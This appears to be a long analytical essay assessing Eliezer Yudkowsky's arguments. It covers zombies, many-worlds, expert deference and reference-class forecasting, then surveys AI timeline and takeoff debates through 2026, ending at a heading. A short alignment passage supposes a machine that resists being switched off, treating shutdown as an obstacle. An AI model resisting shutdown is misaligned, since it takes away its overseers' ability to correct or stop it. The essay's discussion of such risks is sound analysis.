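This is the first of three mistakes that Bentham's Bulldog, a former admirer, discusses in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). The essay's example is an invisible spirit called Casper who makes a planet disappear every thousand years by wishing it away. We can imagine a world without Casper where the same planets disappear at the same times, as long as something else removes them. So even if consciousness affects our behaviour, we can imagine a world without consciousness where everyone behaves identically.

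Yudkowsky's answer to Chalmers was that a zombie should share all the causes of our behaviour. If consciousness is one of them, a world without it is missing a cause, and its zombies write about consciousness for no reason. This is a serious argument, and some philosophers also think that the possibility of zombies implies epiphenomenalism, given a few plausible assumptions. But in his original post, Yudkowsky called epiphenomenalism the standard term for the view and referred readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies. Bentham's Bulldog points out that, according to that entry, people who believe zombies are possible may be interactionists. The critics are right that Yudkowsky misdescribed Chalmers's position, even if his argument against it can be repaired.

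Yudkowsky also didn't dissolve the question. According to Scott Alexander's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, he and Chalmers both believe that people have conscious experiences, but disagree about whether someone who knew the position of every particle could work that out. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how consciousness works, and in *Zombie Responses* (2008) he accepted that "What is consciousness?" is a legitimate question. By the standard he had set a month earlier, he had refuted a position without explaining why people find it convincing. Yet he treated philosophers' continuing debate about zombies as a reason to expect little from philosophy, and wrote that philosophers were "too slow".

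The essay's second example is decision theory, where it relies mostly on Schwarz and MacAskill. The third is Yudkowsky's view that pigs almost certainly aren't conscious because they lack a certain kind of self-reflection. The essay counters with research showing that other mammals share the brain structures associated with human emotions and respond to addictive drugs much as we do. Three examples can't show that someone is "frequently" wrong, but the pig example suggests one way that dissolving a question can go wrong. Self-reflection may well explain why people talk and puzzle about consciousness, but it doesn't follow that an animal that can't puzzle about it feels nothing.

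### Whether a machine "really" wants something

Dissolving has been more useful in alignment, where people often argue about whether a machine could really want anything. The word "want" is like "sound" in the question about the tree falling in the forest, because it groups features that usually occur together in people. Someone who wants coffee imagines having it, chooses actions that will get it, tries the next café if the first is closed, and feels a desire for it. A machine could have some of these features without the others. A chess program compares possible futures and finds another way to win when its opponent blocks the first, but it doesn't try to win when nobody has started a game, and we have no reason to think it feels anything.

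An alignment researcher can ask what mechanism would make a system keep pursuing an outcome when circumstances change, and whether it would treat being switched off as another obstacle. Researchers can investigate these questions without agreeing on what "want" means. For predicting behaviour, asking them dissolves the question of whether the machine really wants anything. A machine that prevents people from switching it off is just as dangerous to them whether or not it has feelings. Whether it has experiences is a separate question, which still matters for deciding how to treat it.

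MIRI turned this approach into a research strategy, which it began calling "deconfusion" in 2018. It held that researchers are as confused about concepts such as goals and agency as mathematicians once were about infinity, and should resolve this confusion before anyone builds a very capable machine. Functional decision theory is part of the same effort. Situations like Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz says practically never arise in our world, could be more common for software. Two copies of a program are much more like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma than any two people are, and someone who has a program's code can run it in advance to see what it will do.

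The strategy has a drawback if clearing up the confusion takes longer than building the machines. MacAskill also doubts that engineers could work out what to build from a tidy theory. He expects the best decision procedure for an AI to be much messier than any of the three theories, and to depend on the AI's computing resources and environment.

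## Distrust of expert consensus

Yudkowsky complained that philosophers were too slow to settle questions. He criticized physicists more strongly, though their record is much better. In 2008 he wrote a long series of posts explaining quantum mechanics, partly to give readers a question they could get right before the experts did.

### Many-worlds against collapse

In quantum mechanics, a particle has a wavefunction, which can combine several possibilities, such as different locations. The wavefunction changes over time according to an equation. Yet when physicists measure where the particle is, they find it in one place. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the standard account for decades, the wavefunction "collapses" to a single result when someone measures the particle. Hugh Everett proposed an alternative in 1957, now called the many-worlds interpretation. It has no collapse, and the same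 equation covers everything, including the measuring device and the physicist. Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe, where a copy of the physicist sees it.

Yudkowsky, in *The Dilemma*, argues that people should already believe the many-worlds interpretation. Many-worlds and collapse both fit every experiment so far, so he compares their simplicity. He says you could write each theory as a computer program and count the lines of code. The collapse program would be longer because it needs an extra rule for measurements.

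He draws on Solomonoff induction, a formal way of setting priors that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the collapse rule took 20 bits (an invented figure), collapse would start out about a million times less likely than many-worlds. Since the two theories predict the same results, evidence would not change those odds.

Scientists traditionally expect a new theory to make a new prediction and pass the test, which many-worlds hadn't done. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that physicists are following the rules of science, and that those rules protect collapse only because someone happened to propose it first. In his view, a person who understands the argument may rightly reach the answer before the field does.

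He chose physics because he thought the comparison was unusually clean. In healthcare or economics, he says, you may not be able to show formally which hypothesis is simplest. That limits what readers can learn from the example, because most of the expert opinions they might want to reject are in subjects like those.

Yudkowsky gives the case for the traditional rules of science in *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*. People easily talk themselves into elegant theories, and the rules don't depend on training them out of it. Researchers can be stubborn, but they earn rewards for making predictions that could fail, and others repeat their experiments. This makes the system more trustworthy than the people in it. Someone who overrules it with a private calculation gives up that protection, which Yudkowsky admits is "not a trivial step".

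After reading Yudkowsky's posts, one reader found many-worlds obvious but was suspicious of himself for believing "the first believable explanation I met". His worry was sensible, because he had learned the subject from an advocate of one side.

### How good is the example?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, rejects the supposed conflict between science and Bayes. Many philosophers already use Bayes's theorem as a model of how science works. Pigliucci says the theorem can't settle the dispute between the two interpretations, because the data fit both equally well, and that simplicity has often favoured the wrong theory. Yudkowsky would agree about the data, since his whole case rests on the prior, so only the objection to simplicity challenges it.

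Several of Pigliucci's readers defended simplicity. Without it, they said, scientists couldn't choose between the many theories that fit the same data, and would be stuck with whichever came first. But scientists already use simplicity informally, which makes Yudkowsky's contrast between science and Bayes look exaggerated. Many-worlds also may not be much simpler than a theory with collapse. One reader pointed out that the collapse rule gives the probabilities of different results, which physicists need to test the theory. If many-worlds needs another rule to recover those probabilities, it loses some of its advantage in simplicity.

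In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies quantum computing, accepts more of the argument. He agrees that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory applies to the whole universe and nobody discovers anything that changes the picture. But he calls the inference "brittle". When he wrote this in 2012, physicists had never tested whether an object could be in two states at once if the states had noticeably different gravitational fields. He described a proposed experiment that would test this. If it failed to show the expected interference pattern, he wrote, that single result could rule out the parallel universes. By contrast, he couldn't think of any plausible discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system.

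Aaronson had bet $100,000 that large quantum computers are possible, so he wasn't timid about extending the theory. He still gave only about even odds that it holds all the way up to everyday objects and the universe as a whole.

The objection is strong because counting lines of code only compares theories that people have already written down, and the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky could be right that many-worlds is better than collapse and still be much too confident that many-worlds is true.

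Scott Alexander defends the general lesson in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. The blogger Topher Hallquist had written that dropping the rules of science because an ideal reasoner wouldn't need them is like abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. Alexander answers that he wants to give experts better tools, not defy them. As a psychiatrist in training, he would ask two of the top psychiatrists in his state the same question and get opposite answers. His patients couldn't wait fifty years for enough studies.

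Alexander's other example is a well-conducted meta-analysis that found evidence of psychic powers. If there were no such powers and nothing was wrong with the studies, results that strong would turn up by chance less than once in eight billion tries. He still doesn't believe in psychic powers, because they were so improbable to begin with. This is a good defence of using priors, but neither example shows that an amateur should overrule experts who agree. In the first, the experts disagree with each other, and in the second, most scientists share Alexander's doubts.

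### When experts fail predictably

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky offers a theory of when to expect experts to be wrong. It starts from the idea of an efficient market. A $20 bill that has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week is probably fake, because thousands of people would have liked to pick up a real one. The first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, applies the same reasoning to share prices. Yudkowsky wouldn't trust his own opinion that a heavily traded share was underpriced, because professionals would already have profited by correcting the price.

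Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. He had got the idea from economists' blogs. When a friend asked how he could claim to know better than the Bank, he replied that nobody who could correct the mistake would profit from doing so. Investors might see it, but they couldn't change the policy, and the Bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew.

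Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) illustrates the governors' position with made-up points for their reputations:

| | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Create little money (respectable) | +10 | 0 |
| Create a lot of money (risky) | +10 | −10 |

Suppose the economy has a 20% chance of booming under the respectable policy and a 55% chance under the risky one. The respectable policy earns the governors 2 points on average (0.2 × 10). The risky one earns them 1 point (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10), so they choose the policy that is much worse for the country. They would switch only if the risky policy had more than a 60% chance of success.

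Yudkowsky describes two other causes of failure. The first is that people who know about a problem sometimes can't convince those who could act. According to Alexander's review, the only intravenous food that US regulators had approved for babies with certain digestive disorders contained the wrong fats, and about a third of the babies who received it died. Doctors had known of a better formula for decades. But parents hear many false medical alarms, and Alexander guesses that of 10,000 affected families, perhaps 100 would find the true one and recognise it.

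In other cases a system is broken in several places at once. If academics want citations and funders want prestige, a project that would save many lives but bring neither may never start. An altruistic academic or funder can't fix this alone, because the project needs both.

In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson praises the book but doubts that these mechanisms explain most failures. In about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he found a single person who could have solved the problem without giving anything up and chose not to. An outsider can't predict that kind of failure by studying incentives.

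The Bank of Japan was also a weaker example than Yudkowsky thought. It began creating far more money in 2013, and he reported that real GDP then grew by 2.3% after a falling trend. Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* used the official data to show that real GDP hadn't been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend. Hausman and Wieland (2015) found that the new policy weakened the yen and raised share prices but had muted effects elsewhere. Growth averaged 0.9% a year from late 2012 to mid-2015, and inflation stayed well below the Bank's 2% target.

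Barnett doesn't conclude that the Bank was wrong to create more money. Since inflation stayed so low, Yudkowsky's defenders can also say that the Bank never achieved what its critics wanted. But that would mean Yudkowsky's prediction was untested, when he had presented it as a success.

### The case for epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty means giving your own reasoning no more weight than that of comparably informed people, and deferring to experts. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, argues for a strong version. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have shared all their reasons. Adam is still 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knew only this should be 60% confident.

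Brier scores, where lower is better, show why:

| | Adam (80%) | Beatrice (40%) | Average of their scores | Outsider (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree is an oak | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The tree is not an oak | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Averaging the two estimates beats picking one at random by 0.04, whatever the tree is. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to think that Adam is the one who got it right, so Lewis says Adam should move to 60% too. If Adam gave his own reasons extra weight, he would be counting them twice, because they have already influenced his 80%.

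Lewis argues for deferring even more to experts. He compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and says the layperson should just use the expert's reading. He also has a good answer to people who think they have found a simple argument that refutes a whole field. Someone who has taken one economics course may think it obvious that a minimum wage destroys jobs. Economists know that argument and still disagree about the policy, so they probably know something the student doesn't.

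Philosophers have debated the same problem. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither should stay confident just because one of the answers is their own. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores who reasoned correctly. If Adam read the evidence properly and Beatrice didn't, the evidence supports Adam, and he would be giving up a justified belief. Kelly may be right, but Beatrice could say the same about herself, so Adam still needs a way to tell which of them reasoned correctly.

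Averaging has a more practical weakness. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true. Each ends up at 80%, so their average is also 80%. But the two pieces of evidence together give odds of 16:1, or 94%. A credence alone doesn't show whether someone has new evidence or the same evidence as everyone else.

Deference can also spread errors. If Beatrice adopts a credence of 60% after talking to Adam, and Charlie then averages everyone's stated views, he counts part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends keeping two credences, one based on your own reading of the evidence and one that also considers other people's views. The first is usually more useful to share. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn. Individual guesses were most accurate when the crowd's average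 counted for about 78% of each guess, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

### Can you tell when you are the exception?

In the same discussion, Lewis reduced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to two claims. One is that experts fail often enough for a careful outsider to do better in a fair number of cases. The other is that the outsider can reliably identify those cases. History has plenty of mistaken experts to support the first claim, but the second is harder to defend.

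Yudkowsky's test for whether to trust experts is to look at their incentives. Experts' behaviour is evidence against a critic only if they would have behaved differently had the critic been right. Suppose the Bank of Japan had a 95% chance of keeping its policy if the policy was good and an 80% chance if it was harmful. By Bayes's theorem, someone who began 50% confident that the policy was good should be only 54% confident after seeing the Bank keep it. The Bank's persistence is therefore weak evidence, whereas a $20 bill that nobody picks up for a week is almost certainly fake, because someone would probably have taken a real one.

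Experts' bias is a reason to give them less weight, but not a reason to trust yourself. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses a field to explain how they are better than its experts. If ideology biases economists, it probably biases amateur economists too, and the professionals still know more. One reader of Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Yudkowsky had incentives too, since he had spent years raising money for research on AI risk.

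Yudkowsky's more modest defence is that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes much less work than making an original discovery. He did this when he sided with the Bank of Japan's critics, who included Ben Bernanke and several Nobel laureates, so he was rebelling less than it first appears. But he used the same method when he endorsed Gary Taubes, a journalist who blamed obesity on refined carbohydrates, and he now says he was badly wrong. Alexander estimates that half of Taubes's claims were false and another quarter were true but already well known.

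It is easier to justify testing an unpopular idea than believing it. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the light boxes that doctors recommend hadn't helped. He put up 130 bright bulbs at home for about $600, and her symptoms mostly went away that winter. One patient can't show that the treatment works in general, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. But he didn't need to think he knew better than the doctors to try it, because even a 10% chance of success would have been worth $600. Lewis accepts this reasoning and says people can work on an idea as if it were true while still deferring to experts about whether it is. An alignment researcher could work on an unpopular theory in the same way.

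### The record

AI researchers' record on AI risk is the strongest evidence for distrusting experts. In the early 2010s, few AI researchers would publicly endorse concern about the risks of general AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky's theory fits this history well, since researchers had little to gain from studying the dangers of machines that didn't exist yet.

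Surveys show a less dramatic change. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to about 70% in the later surveys. Researchers also came to expect human-level AI sooner. In 2022 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 they gave it the same chance of arriving by 2047. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their views may have changed again.

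The 5% figure from 2016 suggests that many researchers had never rejected the risk, even if few of them talked about it. Someone who deferred to that survey had good reason to take the problem seriously. But the survey came a decade after Yudkowsky began writing the Sequences, and until then someone who deferred to experts could have mistaken their silence for disagreement. The surveys support his view that the risk deserved attention, but not his much higher estimate of it.

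Yudkowsky's other technology forecasts were worse. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed them in a 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also argues, less firmly, that Yudkowsky was too confident that a small group could make a sudden breakthrough without much computing power.

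Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first two forecasts, and he later disowned much of his early work. Garfinkel acknowledges Yudkowsky's youth and says the post deliberately concentrates on failures because people already knew about the successes. The post isn't a fair sample of Yudkowsky's forecasts, but it shows that he had been very confident and very wrong about the kind of question on which his readers were most likely to trust him. He has since lost a bet by underestimating how fast AI would improve on certain measures.

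Lewis described the rationalist community's record of dissent as "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". Others in the discussion disagreed, and one said that the physicists they knew thought better of the community's views than Lewis suggested. This is hard to settle from memory, because people remember the times they were right and the experts were wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter imagines someone who proposes 50 government policies, of which the government adopts ten and eight work. The success rate among adopted policies is 80%, but if 30 of the 40 rejected policies would have been disasters, at most 18 of the original 50 were good, or 36%. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem with his Bank of Japan example, since governments are most likely to try ideas that mainstream economists already support. A fair count would need a list of disagreements with experts, written down before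 the outcomes were known.

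## Models of the case against reference classes

Any count of past successes, and any forecast that relies on the past, depends on which cases are included. Kahneman and Tversky, whose work on bias Yudkowsky drew on, also studied how people plan and distinguished two ways of making a forecast. If you take the inside view, you think through the details of the case, including what has to happen and how long each step should take. If you take the outside view, you ignore most of those details and look at how similar past cases turned out. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class.

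Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for planning but thought it was a poor guide to anything really new, such as superintelligent AI. People who worry about AI have argued over this ever since, usually in debates about how soon or how suddenly it will arrive.

### Plans and barrels

In the 1970s Kahneman joined a team that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. He asked everyone to estimate when they would finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert said about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. A few minutes earlier, the expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished after eight years.

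Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes experiments in which people predicted when they would finish a task. People who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. Past finishing dates reflect the unforeseen delays that plans leave out.

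Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works here because each new essay is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. He held this view before he wrote the Sequences. In a 2005 mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he reserved the term for cases where you can look up how a dozen or so nearly identical attempts turned out.

*The Outside View's Domain* (2008) contains an invented dialogue in which Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. A sceptic called Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different things. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that this project will be on time. Phaecrinon then asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light again the next day. Neither can show that the other has picked the wrong comparison.

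For new things, Yudkowsky recommends what he calls the weak inside view, which means thinking about the causes at work and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments are very lopsided. He doesn't expect the precision of engineers, who know how each part of a moon rocket behaves and so can plot its course before anyone has launched one.

Plato makes the best objection in the dialogue. He argues that we trust engineers' calculations because similar calculations have worked before, so the outside view tells us when to trust the inside view. The weak inside view has no such record. Yudkowsky wanted to compare it with simple extrapolation in historical cases where the two had clashed, but he couldn't think of any. His own early technology forecasts, which Garfinkel collected, give little reason to trust the weak inside view.

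### Three reference classes for AI

The LessWrong user taw argued that people should dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion because it belongs in the same class as other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Others compare AI to earlier technologies, or to the arrival of a new species.

| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic movements | Groups that expected the end of the world or a new age | The great change won't happen |
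| Technologies | Farming, industry, computers | Growth speeds up, many people share the gains, and humans stay in charge |
| New species | The arrival of humans | The more capable newcomer takes over |

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". Averaging the answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first class implies no chance of catastrophe, the second 1% and the third 50%. Equal weights give 17%. Giving the third a weight of 10% and splitting the rest evenly gives about 5.5%. Defending either choice requires saying which features of AI matter most, such as whether it pursues goals of its own, and that requires a model of AI.

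This is a good argument against treating any one class as the obvious choice, but it doesn't show that causal models do better. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the issue is how well tested someone's concepts are. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had performed when others used them to make predictions.

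In 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people were using "outside view" for extrapolating a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments on planning had tested reference classes, but people were using their prestige to support methods the experiments had not tested. One well-known AI forecast appeared on both his list of things people called outside views and his list of things they called inside views. He suggested dropping both terms and naming the specific method instead.

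Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling all these things "reference class forecasting". He proposed a test: if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, you are making an analogy. One reader answered that even a forecast from the past ten years requires judging that next year will be similar, so the difference is one of degree. That is true, but the differences in degree are large, since a student's next essay is much more like the last one than a superintelligent machine is like a plough.

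### Hanson and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

Hanson and Yudkowsky had their main debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself until it was far more capable than anything else in the world, which he called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes a passage that gives his expected timescale as weeks or hours.

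Hanson also expected enormous change. He looked at how quickly brains, populations and economies had grown, and found long periods of steady growth broken by a few sudden accelerations.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 times |

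Another speed-up of 57 to 267 times would make the economy double every three to fourteen weeks. Hanson himself estimated a little less, between a week and a month. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for IEEE Spectrum, he noted that each earlier transition had taken much less time than the previous era's economy took to double, so he thought this one would take a few years at most. But he expected the growth to be spread across many firms, as industrial growth was, because ideas leak out of firms and competitors copy each other.

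Hanson also cited Douglas Engelbart's team, which tried to improve its own tools. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computers, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson thought that if any small group could pull away from everyone else by improving its own tools, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. He concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few big ones.

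Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its causes would change. Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per dollar, had held for decades, but human engineers thinking at human speed had produced it. If better-designed minds did the work a million times faster, progress should speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much. He thought brains fed their gains back into themselves much more strongly than Engelbart's team did, which was why human brains had taken over the world and the team hadn't.

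Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%. He also gave a 25–50% chance that his own series of growth eras wouldn't continue as before, so he wasn't treating his reference class as certain.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has been right about everything. In the comments on the review, readers favored Hanson on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. One said the importance of computing power was surprising under Yudkowsky's models. Others defended Yudkowsky because better algorithms had let small models match much larger ones. Hanson had expected copies of human brains to come before hand-coded AI, and had thought well of Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Neither approach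 led to today's systems. But these are mostly disagreements about how people would build AI, and it's too early to say who was right about foom.

### Forecasts from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI would transform the world. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do this, using biological comparisons ("anchors") such as the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and the computation evolution did to produce that brain. She then estimated when someone could afford the training, given falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the report gave a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

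Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), another invented dialogue. It starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the power of computers to that of the brain and predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky had made the same sort of prediction as a young man, but gave it up because a machine that doesn't copy the brain's methods might need far more or far less computation than a brain. He thought people could predict that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but could hardly ever say when until it was about two years away.

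Defenders of the report answered that he had taken it too literally. Even if you can't work out the date from the brain, the brain might still help you put limits on it. For instance, if training an AI took no more computation than evolution did, the date when someone could afford that much computation would be a rough upper limit.

Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve as companies used more computation, and says events mostly supported her assumptions against her critics. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, though he gave few numbers of his own apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. Someone who followed his advice to ignore Cotra's report would have missed a good description of how AI was about to improve.

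### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

In the autumn of 2021, shortly before he published his attack on Cotra's method, Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one. That earlier growth, about 19% a year, would be fast enough for everyone to notice that something strange was happening. He reasoned that before anyone built an extremely useful AI, someone would build a slightly less useful one and make money from it. Yudkowsky thought that AI might have only a modest effect on the economy until shortly before it became dangerous. He accepted that some trends would look smooth, but doubted that anyone could tell in advance which ones mattered.

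Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their predictions differed most about the period just before the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

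Yudkowsky had given AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had considered their models equally good should therefore put two-thirds of their confidence in Yudkowsky's. If AI had failed, they would have moved only slightly towards Christiano's, to 52%. But Yudkowsky had also considered gold unlikely, and Christiano had given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which neither AI system did. The bet is fair evidence that Yudkowsky had a better sense of how fast AI was improving at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, since four years of fast, steady progress would also have produced a gold medal.

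### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. From June to October, they forecast dozens of questions, from near-term technology to human extinction by 2100. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

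| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Superforecasters often start with base rates, so their method may explain some of the gap between the two groups, but the tournament didn't isolate its effect. The groups also differed in what they knew about AI and how worried they were at the start.

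In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. The superforecasters' forecasts implied a 2.3% chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, compared with 8.6% for the experts. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance, and experts 21.4%, that AI would do as well as it did on a standard set of competition mathematics problems.

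On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95, the experts' 0.84 and Yudkowsky's 0.71, all much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. This was a failure for the superforecasters, whose methods had worked so well on questions about geopolitics. But across all the near-term questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

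### The forecasts of 2026

Kokotajlo has gone furthest in forecasting from a model of the specific case. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Alexander says in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader could mistake it for a slightly garbled history. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Its scenario "AI 2027" described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027.

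In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario on the things they could measure. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. By then Kokotajlo expected AI to replace human programmers only in late 2029, but in April he moved his forecast to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

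The biggest change came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use 1.7 times as the acceleration due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

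*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause. If the true speed-up were 1.1 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.08 times.

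Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. They also admit that even their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. They couldn't establish why. For one of the new forecasts, they kept the old model and used only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those futures could also be wrong about what happens next.

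The project had already criticized an earlier method, which extrapolated the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what task length AI must reach to replace programmers, and people disagree about the shape of the trend. Like the November forecasts, the method combined an extrapolation with an argument for choosing that trend, so it isn't clearly an inside view or an outside view.

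The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some people are overreacting, and says they should have changed their minds months earlier, when AI companies were already describing how fast their work was going.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 10–20% chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers can keep producing big advances if computing power is fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040. His forecast has also changed. According to a summary of an earlier podcast, he expected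 AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

### Fast progress and catastrophe
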